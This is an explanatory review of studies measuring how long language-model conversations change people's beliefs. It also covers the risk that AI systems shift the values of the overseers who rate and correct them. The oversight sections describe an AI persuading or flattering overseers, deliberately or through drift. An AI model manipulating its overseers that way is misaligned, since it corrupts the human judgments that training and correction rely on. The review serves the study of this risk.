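# Lasting changes in people's beliefs and values after conversations with language models

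## How lasting changes of belief and value are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's minds in conversation. Between 2023 and 2026, psychologists, political scientists and AI researchers tried to measure how much by having volunteers talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory, a policy or a moral question, then comparing their answers with those of people who had no such conversation. Many of these studies stopped at the end of the session. Fewer teams questioned the same people again after two weeks, a month or, in one case, most of a year.

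The results matter for AI development because developers rely on human judgment to train, correct and approve their systems. An *overseer* is a person who makes these judgments. Overseers include paid raters who pick the better of two answers, engineers who read an AI agent's code before it runs, and outside auditors who test a model before release. Raters' choices matter because training pushes the model towards the answers they pick. As the work gets harder to check, overseers turn to other AI systems for help. *Amplified oversight* is any arrangement in which AI systems help an overseer judge work that the overseer could not judge alone. Overseers then spend much of their day reading explanations that AI systems wrote. If these explanations can change overseers' views, the overseers' approval is a less reliable check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg,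 Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions auditors' judgments among the things that a system with bad aims could try to sway. A lasting change matters more than one that fades overnight because it affects all of an overseer's later ratings, not just one day's.

### Belief, attitude, moral judgment and value

Suppose a woman thinks that hens in cages suffer badly. That is a *belief*, something a person takes to be true. She also wants parliament to ban the cages. That is an *attitude*, how far a person favours or opposes a policy, candidate or group. When a researcher describes a farmer who keeps forty hens in cages, the woman rates his conduct as very wrong, 8 on a 9-point scale. This is a *moral judgment*, a verdict on how wrong a particular act is. She may also hold that the suffering of animals counts for nearly as much as that of people. That would be a *value*, a standing standard that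 guides many judgments and choices. It would affect what she buys, how she votes and how she judges cases she hasn't yet been asked about.

Now a chatbot convinces her that modern cages cause little distress. Her belief has changed, and her support for the ban probably drops as well, since the point of the ban was to prevent suffering. She still holds the same value but has applied it to a new fact. An experimenter who sees only the change in her attitude cannot tell whether her belief or her value changed. She may also accept the new fact and still support the ban because her party does. Her judgment of the farmer could soften for a reason unrelated to hens, for example because the chatbot pointed out that he is close to bankruptcy.

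To show that a value has changed, an experimenter would have to find that many judgments shifted together, including some on topics the conversation didn't cover, and that people's choices changed accordingly. This is hard to do with a short survey. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had participants rate the immorality of single acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The punishments participants wanted for those acts did not reliably change with their ratings. The study measured moral judgments, so "values" in its title is too strong.

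### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) followed all the usual steps in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants first read a political statement and rate their agreement on three items, each from 0 to 100. The average is their starting score. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treated group or a control group. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects nobody measured, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment. Treated participants talk with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position. They must stay for at least two turns and can continue for up to ten (the average was seven turns and nine minutes). They then rate the same three items again. A month later, the researchers ask them to rate the items once more.

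If the control group simply waits while the treated group talks with a chatbot, the two groups might differ afterward because the treated participants are tired or enjoyed the novelty of the chat. An *active control* group removes this problem by also talking with a chatbot, but about something unrelated. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

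These experiments usually study *overt persuasion*, in which the model openly argues for a position. In *covert persuasion*, someone slants a model's ordinary answers towards a position without telling the user. The same before-and-after design works for both.

Some studies rely on participants' own reports of how much their views have changed. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk with a model once a week for four weeks, and asked them after each session how much the conversation had changed their views. This is simpler than comparing two ratings with those of a control group, but people often misjudge whether their views have changed. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) asked participants whether their view had shifted since an earlier question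 in the same survey. Of those whose answers had changed, half said their view was about the same, and another 11 per cent reported a change in the wrong direction.

### Immediate effect, Cohen's d and persistence ratio

The *immediate effect* is the difference in average scores between treated and control participants just after the conversation. If the treated group averages 62 points and the control group 52, the immediate effect is 10 points. Researchers usually also adjust for starting scores, which reduces noise considerably.

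Points on a 0–100 scale are hard to compare with points on a nine-point scale, so many papers also report *Cohen's d*, a difference between averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the scores:

d = difference between averages ÷ standard deviation

With a spread of 25 points, a 10-point effect gives a d of 0.4. In a group of like-minded students whose scores spread by only 10 points, the same effect gives a d of 1.0. If the spread shrinks between two surveys, d can grow even though the averages stay the same. d alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an effect has decayed.

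For decay the useful figure is the *persistence ratio*, the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect, with both effects taken from the same people:

persistence ratio = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect

Suppose that 1,000 people talk with a persuasive chatbot and that a control group's views don't change. Half of the treated people shift by 16 points immediately and keep 8 of those points a month later. The other half shift by 4 points and keep none. The immediate effect is the average of 16 and 4, or 10 points, and the effect at follow-up is the average of 8 and 0, or 4 points. The persistence ratio is the follow-up effect divided by the immediate effect, or 0.4. Dropout can easily distort this ratio, for example if some of the people who hardly moved skip the second survey.

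| Who answers the second survey (invented numbers) | Their immediate effect | Their effect a month later | Ratio in the same people | Later effect ÷ everyone's immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All except half of the least moved | 12 | 5.3 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Only the most moved | 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The last column mistakenly divides the later effect among the people who came back by the initial effect among everybody, which in the worst case doubles the true figure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues avoided this by using only people who had answered both times, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues by taking both effects from the same conversations. Even with this matching, the ratio is somewhat too high in this example, because the people who returned also kept more of their change. If both halves had kept the same share, the matched ratio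 would have been right regardless of who dropped out.

### Four threats and the usual guards

*Differential attrition* occurs when the people who skip the follow-up differ between treated and control groups, which undoes the similarity that random assignment created. Researchers usually begin by comparing dropout rates. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether people resist a chatbot more once they know that it means to persuade them, lost 6.3 per cent of its control group and about 8 per cent of each treated group, a difference that chance could easily produce. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), on voice chatbots, lost 29 per cent of its participants and found no evidence that dropout depended on the condition, with a p-value of 0.064. This is only weak reassurance, because chance alone would produce differences at least that large about one time in sixteen.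 Both studies measured dropout within a single session, and people have far more opportunity to drop out over several weeks. Even equal dropout rates do not rule out differential attrition, since annoyed people may leave one group and bored people the other in the same numbers.

Better checks test how much dropout could have changed the results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues filled in missing ratings with the same participants' starting ratings, which assumes the conversation had no effect on anyone who left, and their main results held. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that dropout during the session differed between conditions in two of their four studies, and calculated *Lee bounds*. This method removes the surplus respondents from the group that lost fewer people, first by cutting those with the highest scores and then, separately, those with the lowest. If an effect remains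 after each cut, selective dropout is unlikely to have created it. These checks aren't possible for *Talk2AI*, because Carrillo and colleagues kept only the 770 of 2,644 registered people who completed every session and passed the quality checks. The data therefore describe only people willing to argue with a chatbot for four consecutive weeks.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people picked for extreme scores to score nearer the average next time. Ratings vary partly by chance, because of a person's mood, for example, or a misread question. Among people who rate their belief in a conspiracy theory at 90, chance will have raised more ratings than it lowered, so their average will tend to fall by the following week even without a conversation. A study that recruits only strong believers will therefore tend to find a drop in belief even if its chatbot has no effect. To correct for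 this, researchers select a control group in the same way, so that its ratings regress by the same amount, and subtract its change from the change in the group that talked to the chatbot.

This works only if the selection is the same in both conditions. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above the midpoint of the scale and for strictness when it was below. It therefore always pushed ratings toward the middle, where chance alone would tend to move them. Ratings in the control condition started near the middle on average, so chance would have moved them less. Teng and colleagues recognized this problem and report that a further analysis ruled out this explanation.

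A *demand effect* occurs when participants change their answers to suit what they think the researcher wants. Comparison with an active control group that chatted about an unrelated subject gives limited protection, because only the participants who have just spent nine minutes hearing the case for a policy can guess why they are being asked to rate it again. The simplest safeguard is not to tell participants the study's purpose, as in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an experiment on opinions about defence spending. Another, proposed by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2017), is to hint to some participants that the researcher hopes for a higher answer and to others that the researcher hopes for a lower one. The difference between the two groups' answers then puts a limit on how large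 the demand effect could be among participants who received no hint.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested five designs on more than 12,000 people, randomly giving some participants information about the study's purpose. They argue that online survey experiments are robust to demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researcher wants. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence and conclude that the impact of these effects is probably limited. However, Mummolo and Peterson studied ordinary survey experiments, and a chatbot that argues for one side makes the purpose more obvious than most surveys do. A late follow-up gives some extra protection because, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out, politeness towards a researcher is unlikely to explain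 an effect that is still there months later.

People who are asked the same question twice may remember their first answer and either repeat it or judge the new one against it. Just after a conversation, this keeps the second rating close to the first and hides part of the change. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared experiments with and without a first rating, found that the results tended to agree, and recommended asking twice because it is more precise. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 Americans and found that effects were about 20 per cent smaller on average when participants had already answered the question. The standard error, which expresses the uncertainty of an estimate, also fell by about half, so they still prefer asking twice for most purposes. Researchers can check for this distortion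 by leaving out the first rating for a random part of the sample.

At the follow-up, memory has the opposite effect and can make a change look more lasting than it is. A treated participant who remembers moving to 70, and repeats that answer to be consistent, looks durably persuaded. Comparison with the control group cannot correct for this, because its members repeat answers that never moved. The main safeguard is a longer delay before the follow-up. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that after four months most respondents could not recall their earlier answers, but many chatbot studies follow up after two weeks or a month.

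Both distortions raise the persistence ratio. If the first rating reduced the immediate effect in the hypothetical study by 20 per cent, the true immediate effect was 12.5 points, not 10. The 4 points that remained are then 32 per cent of that effect rather than 40. Correcting for people who repeated their earlier answers would lower the ratio further.

### "Still significant" and "did not decay"

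Suppose that the 4 points left after a month in the invented study have a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, from 1 to 7. Because the interval excludes zero, the researchers can say that the effect is still significant at follow-up, even though six of the original ten points have gone. With a large enough sample, even a small remaining effect is significant. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, for example, an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 and remained significant.

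A claim that an effect did not decay compares the effect at two times, and that comparison needs its own test. A small study might find an effect of 10 points on the day of the conversation and 6 points two weeks later, with a confidence interval for the change that runs from a loss of 10 to a gain of 2. The loss is not significant, yet the data fit the complete disappearance of the effect about as well as they fit a slight increase. Teng and colleagues, with 47 people at follow-up, inferred persistence partly from the lack of a significant difference between ratings just after the conversation and two weeks later. The average ratings had moved a little further in the chatbot's direction, which supports their conclusion, but a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of changes. To support a claim of no decay, researchers have to decide in advance how large a loss would be too small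 to matter, say 2 points on a 100-point scale, and then show that the whole interval lies inside that limit. This is called an equivalence test, and passing one usually takes far more than 47 people.

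## Before 2023: the worry about overseers, and what was known about persuasion

Before chatbots could argue well, AI safety researchers were already worried that AI systems could change the values of the humans who judge them, but they had almost no data. Political scientists had measured how long persuasion lasts in many studies of campaign mail, television ads, fact-checks and doorstep conversations.

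### How an AI system could change its overseer

Suppose an overseer rates a medical chatbot's answers about when a doctor may tell relatives about a patient's illness. At first she marks down every answer that allows the doctor to break a confidence. The chatbot explains its reasoning each time, and after several hundred explanations she accepts more exceptions. Her ratings then train the next version to make those exceptions too. The ratings alone can't show whether she learned something from sound explanations or whether the old version merely persuaded her into a mistake that the new one has now picked up.

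The argument behind this example is that training passes the overseer's values on to the system, the system writes much of what she reads, and what she reads can change her values.

AI safety researchers discussed this worry online in 2018, starting from a known weakness of machine learning. A program that classifies ordinary photographs well can fail on pictures unlike those it learned from, or on pictures altered slightly to fool it. Human moral judgment might also be reliable only in fairly familiar situations. If a computer game accidentally produced creatures that seemed to have feelings, would it be wrong to switch the game off? Would it help to save the game first, with no plan to resume it? Few people have settled views on this, so a fluent argument could probably push them either way.

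Some researchers doubted the comparison between people and image classifiers. People can reason slowly, and they often notice when an argument's conclusion feels wrong. Human reasoning has also coped with surroundings very different from those in which it evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to their training examples. Others replied that reasoning and gut feeling sometimes go wrong together, especially when a person wants the conclusion to be true, and that defences that work against human persuaders might fail against a system that searches much harder for a convincing argument. Both sides accepted that some inputs lead people to judge badly, but they disagreed about how common such inputs are and how urgent the problem is.

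### Deliberate manipulation and accidental drift

A person or an AI system might deliberately manipulate someone's values for its own benefit. The researchers thought that such attackers would have an advantage over defenders. An attacker can check whether the target now agrees, and can train a system to make agreement more likely. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful argument, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Refusing to hear any outside argument would protect a person's values but also prevent her from correcting them.

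People's values can drift even when no one has bad intentions. A user might ask an AI system to help her work out what she really values, and the system might look for the arguments she finds most convincing. Some of these will convince her because they contain errors she cannot spot.

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, described how ordinary commercial training could have a similar result. Assistants trained on customers' ratings will tend to tell people what they want to hear. In the future Barnes thought most likely, assistants learn to give strong arguments for the user's existing position and weak versions of the opposing ones. An overseer who worked with such an assistant might never change sides but would become surer of what she already thought. An experiment that measures only movement towards a position chosen by the researcher could easily miss this. A ban on persuasive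 uses of AI would not prevent it, since nobody involved is trying to persuade anyone. Barnes therefore recommended both banning manipulative uses and ending training on naive customer feedback.

### Early proposals to study the human side

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should test human judges before relying on them. Their main example was debate, a form of amplified oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. They expected that a judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone points it out could reach answers beyond her unaided ability, while a judge who welcomes statements that flatter her bias would reward debaters for supplying more of them. This suggested a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails, though they called the threshold an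 intuition and did not know which side of it most people fall on.

Language models in 2019 could not debate in ordinary prose, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters instead. They had tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, a lay judge who was present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they never noticed it. In a later debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. These were only a few trials, but they suggest that a judge's errors can depend heavily on the format.

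Research on forecasting had found that a brief course in probability improved people's predictions even one to two years later, and Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in a similar way. They asked whether a judge picks the right side and how to help her do so, but not whether she still has the same values after a thousand debates.

Barnes came closer to that question and tried to estimate how persuasive AI could become. She considered three kinds of system:

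- a highly persuasive AI that about half of people would come to trust above their other sources of information, even after a warning that it might be lying
- a companion that could influence its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner
- an assistant so reliable in daily matters that its user lets it filter the news and trusts it on questions she cannot check

Assuming about $100 million of dedicated effort, she gave chances of 15, 30 and 30 per cent respectively that each would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods. She called these numbers very made-up. She also thought the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of more standard alignment failures.

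Her doubts came partly from the evidence on political persuasion. Canvassing seemed to have little effect, and only about 5 per cent of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. People had probably also evolved to be hard for strangers to manipulate. But human persuaders have little time for each person, and AI would remove that limit. She calculated that $100 million would pay volunteers for 30 million ten-minute chats, which could all be used as training data.

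Barnes also pointed out that persuasion doesn't have to be permanent to matter, because a system only has to win enough trust that the person comes back before the effect wears off. So a low persistence ratio is less reassuring when an overseer talks with the same system every day than when a volunteer talks with it once.

### Political campaigns: an average effect near zero

Irving and Askell thanked Josh Kalla, a political scientist, for feedback on their paper. Kalla would run a field experiment on chatbots in 2026, but at the time he was studying how well campaigns persuade voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments. In a typical one, a real campaign contacted a random set of voters by mail, by phone or in person, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters the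 campaign hadn't contacted.

| Setting | Average effect on the vote, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 (−0.20 to 4.45) |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 (−2.52 to 1.35) |
| Primary elections | 4.51 (−1.40 to 10.42) |
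| Ballot measures | 3.23 (1.44 to 5.03) |

An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign wins over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the data. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine studies with Working America, an organisation whose canvassers talk with voters face to face. These studies increased the evidence on personal contact in general elections more than tenfold, and their average effect was also zero.

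Campaign contact long before an election appeared to work at first. The confidence interval for the average immediate effect just includes zero, largely because of one study of a statewide race. Without that study, the average is 3.2 points and clearly positive, but excluding a study after seeing its results weakens the case. The evidence that effects fade is easier to see in individual experiments. In one, television ads shifted the vote by 5.4 points immediately, but the later estimate was −0.2.

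Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to what voters already know. By election day most people have heard the arguments they care about, and nearly all of them choose by the candidates' party labels. Campaigns do persuade voters on ballot measures, which carry no party label.

### A conversation whose effect lasted three months

The best evidence for lasting change came after an earlier study was retracted. That study, published in *Science* in 2014, had reported that a short conversation could durably change opinions about gay marriage. Broockman and Kalla uncovered problems with it when they tried to repeat it. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), the retraction came within months, after the first author admitted to falsifying details of the study, including the data collection.

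Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, then ran a real experiment on a related subject. In Miami, 56 canvassers had conversations of about ten minutes with voters at their doors. The treated voters discussed transgender people and a local law that protected them from discrimination. The control group talked with canvassers about recycling, which made it an active control. Canvassers asked treated voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, then encouraged them to connect that experience with the lives of transgender people. Of the 501 voters who came to the door, 429 answered a survey three days later and 385 answered one after three months. The researchers presented the surveys as general opinion research and placed the relevant questions among dozens of others, which should have limited demand effects.

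Treated voters felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a feeling thermometer scale. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. On a broader index of acceptance, the treated group scored higher in all four surveys, the last taken three months after the conversation.

The results for the law are less certain. The two groups supported it equally after three days and after three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group did not know the word "transgender", and they registered a plan to define it from the six-week survey onwards. With the definition, treated voters were 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. Everyone then watched an ad attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By three months the ad's effect had disappeared and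 the gap was 0.30 points. The three-month gap is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction.

The study cannot give a persistence ratio, because participants did not rate their views just after the conversation. Much of the change could have faded in the first three days without anyone noticing. Broockman and Kalla also could not tell which part of the conversation mattered. They designed the conversation around laboratory findings that attitudes change more durably when people do some of the thinking themselves.

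### Fact-checks: half the effect gone in a week

Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, measured decay more directly. During the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign, they ran eight experiments on 17,629 people in all. They showed participants false political claims and fact-checks of them, then asked again later how accurate the claims were.

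The article reported a persistence ratio of 66 per cent after one week and 50 per cent after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, a correction notice from 2026, explains that both figures were wrong because they came from an outdated version of the analysis. The corrected ratios are 48.9 per cent after one week and 34.3 per cent after more than two weeks. The interval for the later figure runs from −7 to 76 per cent, so the effect could have disappeared completely or mostly survived. Of the six claims that the researchers followed for more than two weeks, only one still showed a clear effect of the fact-check, and that effect had barely faded. It concerned a false claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of migrant children from their families.

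Fact-checks also changed beliefs far more than attitudes. They changed how warmly participants felt towards the people and institutions in the claims by 0.80 points, about a thirteenth of the effect on beliefs. (The article had reported a smaller effect because of an error in the code.) People can evidently accept that a claim about a politician is false and still feel almost the same about the politician.

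### What a well-informed person would have predicted in 2022

Someone who knew this research in 2022 would probably have expected a chatbot to move people by a few points on an unfamiliar policy and hardly at all on a presidential candidate close to an election. They would also have expected facts to change what people believe but have little effect on whom or what they support. They would have expected about half of any change to fade within weeks. A reader of the draft by Coppock and colleagues would have slightly overestimated how much would last, because the draft still contained the errors.

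It was harder to predict how persuasion would affect belief in conspiracy theories. Barnes suspected that many absurd-seeming beliefs serve mainly to show loyalty to a group. She thought such beliefs were probably easier to change than the ones people act on, but also less important.

The Miami experiment was the main reason to expect more. Like the canvassers, and unlike a television ad, a chatbot can ask people for their reasons and respond to each answer. But a sceptic could reasonably have attributed the Miami result to the presence of a person who had taken the trouble to come to the door.

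There was much less evidence about overseers. These experiments tested brief contact with a message, often a single conversation or fact-check, whereas an overseer may read an AI system's explanations every working day for years. Barnes's closest comparison was the influence of friends and partners, which she thought was probably much larger than a canvasser's, but she found little data on it.

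## 2024: conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

Psychologists had long treated conspiracy theories as a standard example of beliefs that resist evidence. A common explanation was that the theories meet a need, such as feeling in control or special, which gives believers a motive to ignore counterarguments. Earlier attempts to weaken such beliefs had an average effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. In September 2024, *Science* published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They reported effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations after a conversation of about eight minutes with a chatbot. They found no decline after two months, whereas the fact-checks of the 2020 election campaign had lost about half of their effect within a week.

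Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories had failed because they gave everyone the same rebuttal. Two people who believe that the US government staged the September 11 attacks may rely on different evidence, one on the collapse of a building that no plane hit and the other on unusual trading in airline shares. A leaflet about the building doesn't address the second person's evidence, but a language model can answer whichever point the person raises.

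### How the conversations worked

Study 1 took place over four days in January 2024. The researchers recruited Americans from an online panel, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants first rated 15 popular conspiracy theories. Each then described a theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept 72 per cent of the 1,055 people who got this far, excluding those who had not described a real conspiracy theory, who rated theirs below 50 or whose theory the model had summarised wrongly.

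A computer assigned 60 per cent of the believers to the treatment. For each of them, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the theory, the person's evidence and their rating, and told it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The participant's written evidence was the first message, so the model's first reply addressed it. The conversation lasted three rounds, and the model's replies often ran to several hundred words. Participants knew they were talking with an AI. The other 40 per cent, an active control group, chatted with the model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated the summary sentence again.

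Treated participants lowered their belief by 16.8 points more than the control group (95 per cent interval 13.8 to 19.7). Just over a quarter of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The Cohen's d of 1.15 makes the effect look even larger than the point difference does, because all participants had to start above the midpoint, which kept their ratings close together. Belief in the control group fell by only 1 per cent, so regression to the mean played little part within the session, which lasted about half an hour.

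More participants had named a conspiracy theory than earlier surveys of Americans would suggest, perhaps because rating a list of 15 theories had put the subject in their minds. This concerned Costello, Pennycook and Rand, so they dropped the list for Study 2, in February and March 2024. They also blocked pasting, so that participants could not easily have another chatbot write their answers. The conversations reduced belief by 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). In a third group, recruited through a supplier whose survey-takers are less attentive, the reduction was 11.0 points.

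A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. Later experiments, including *Just the Facts* (2026), found that the effect came mainly from the evidence the model supplied. However, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

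### Committed believers and curious visitors

The conversations also reduced belief in politically charged conspiracy theories. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points, and belief in conspiracy theories about the COVID-19 pandemic fell by 11.8 points. Belief fell more among people who trusted AI or public institutions.

Participants also rated how important their theory was to their understanding of the world, and the conversation reduced belief less among those who rated it higher. At the top of that scale, the reduction was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly as large as the Study 2 average. A second analysis, which used an algorithm to estimate effects for people with different combinations of traits, gave a median reduction of 9.7 points for the same group. The conversation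 probably does reduce belief among deeply committed believers, but the size of the reduction is unclear from this study.

Beth Barnes had guessed in 2021 that beliefs of this kind would change more easily than beliefs people act on. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to find out whether people's actions changed too. After the conversation, treated participants in Study 2 reported stronger intentions to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory did not reliably change, but it was low to begin with. For the only test of actual behaviour, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a petition against each person's theory, which the person could then sign. Some petitions didn't oppose the theory. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, got a petition for more openness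 about aliens. The researchers dropped the measure after crowd workers judged that only 199 of 404 petitions opposed the theory in question.

The researchers paid the participants in their experiments, so the results don't show who would talk to such a chatbot by choice. They also put a version on a public website, DebunkBot, and *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined what visitors did there. More than 30,000 people came, but most left without finishing. Those who finished and shared their data were mainly Democrats, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of visitors withheld their data, which Dollman regretted because people that wary of researchers are the most important to include in a study of conspiracy beliefs.

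In this group 61 per cent became less certain of their theory, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent became more certain. Dollman had no control group and no follow-up. Some visitors were probably joking, and 6 per cent rated their theory at 0 both before and after, so they had no belief to debunk. The figures therefore can't confirm the size of the effect. An average fall in certainty can still include many people who become more certain, though some of the 17 per cent will have given a higher second rating by chance.

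### Theories that the chatbot never mentioned

In Study 1, the researchers also used the list of 15 theories to test whether a conversation about one theory affects belief in others. For each participant, they left out any item that matched the theory discussed. Average belief in the remaining theories fell by 3.1 points in the treated group, and two months later it was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

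Those averages include many theories that participants had never believed, whose ratings had little room to fall. For theories that participants had first rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and by 3.3 points in the control group, which talked about pets, firefighters or health care. Regression to the mean would produce such a drop in the control group, since the researchers selected these theories for their high first ratings. The treatment conversation therefore accounts for about 6 of the 9.4 points. After two months the gap between the groups was 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4), nearly as large as on the day of the conversation.

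This is perhaps the study's most interesting result on whether conversations can change more than single beliefs, because a discussion of the moon landings supplies no facts about the death of Princess Diana. Participants may have begun to demand better evidence in general, which would be closer to a change of value than giving up one theory is. Or they may have concluded only that popular conspiracy theories tend to be wrong. Either change would lower their ratings of other conspiracy theories, so those ratings cannot show which one occurred.

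### What the follow-ups covered

Only Study 1 supports the word "durably" in the title. The researchers contacted its participants again after 10 days, when 631 answered, and after two months, when 529 did. Study 2 had about twice as many participants but no follow-up.

Among the people who answered, average belief in the chosen theory barely changed in the two months after the conversation. The estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3, which excludes a rebound of more than about a seventh of the original effect.

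The follow-ups covered only Study 1, which still narrows the claim. Study 1 began with the list of theories that the researchers later removed as a precaution, and it had the larger immediate effect. The article describes the question about a theory's importance only for Study 2, so the follow-ups can't show whether the most committed believers kept their new views. They also can't show whether, two months later, people still intended to unfollow anyone.

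Dropout is the other weakness. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested how much it mattered by assuming that everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original belief. The effect was then 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). But in the article, these people are 14 per cent of the sample, which is close to the dropout rate at 10 days (about 16 per cent) and less than half the rate at two months (about 32 per cent). If the 32 per cent missing at two months had all returned to their original belief, which is a harsh assumption, and everyone else had kept the full 16.8 points, the average would be roughly 11.4 points, or two thirds of the effect.

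People who returned for the follow-up had initially believed the theory about as strongly as those who dropped out. The article does not compare how much the conversation had changed each group's beliefs, which matters more for durability. If people who had changed their minds were more willing to return, the follow-up would overstate the lasting effect.

### The correction

In February 2026 the article won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the publisher of *Science* awards. In June the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while editors investigate. Phelan (2026), in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reported that the rules for excluding participants differed between the article and the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public data file. As a result,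 other researchers had trouble reproducing some of the published numbers.

Some of the problems were visible in the manuscript. The abstract lists 2,190 believers, but the samples in the methods section, 774 for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, add up to 2,327. The gender counts for Study 2 add up to only 1,407.

Costello and his co-authors sent *Science* their raw data and a corrected analysis, and reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026) that no finding or conclusion would change. On 29 September the team released corrected data as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It covers 748 participants in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people,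 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation.

Study 1, the sole basis for the claim that the effect lasts, shrank by only 3 per cent, and Study 2 by 13 per cent. The new description keeps the statements that belief fell by about 20 per cent and that the effect remained after two months. A smaller problem is that the article described its main intervals as based on robust standard errors, which allow for uneven scatter in the data, while the original code used ordinary standard errors, as does the correction. This changes the apparent precision of the estimates but not their values. The 16.8 and 12.3 points are the 2024 values and are best treated as approximate. The recalculated effects are in a companion package with the code and figures. Nothing in the correction suggests that the effect was an artefact.

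Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. This independent replication is better reassurance than a reanalysis by the original team. Nyhan gave no effect sizes and mentioned no follow-up, so the experiments support the immediate effect but don't show how long it lasts.

### Later follow-ups

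The evidence on durability comes from researchers who had worked on the original study, together with new colleagues. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran an experiment in January 2025 and reported it in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on theories that were only days old, one after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025.

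| Experiment | Immediate effect on the theory discussed, in points | Time to follow-up | People who returned | Subject of the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, Study 1 | 16.8 | 10 days | 631 of 774 | Same theory and 15 others |
| The same | 16.8 | 2 months | 529 of 774 | Same theory and 15 others |
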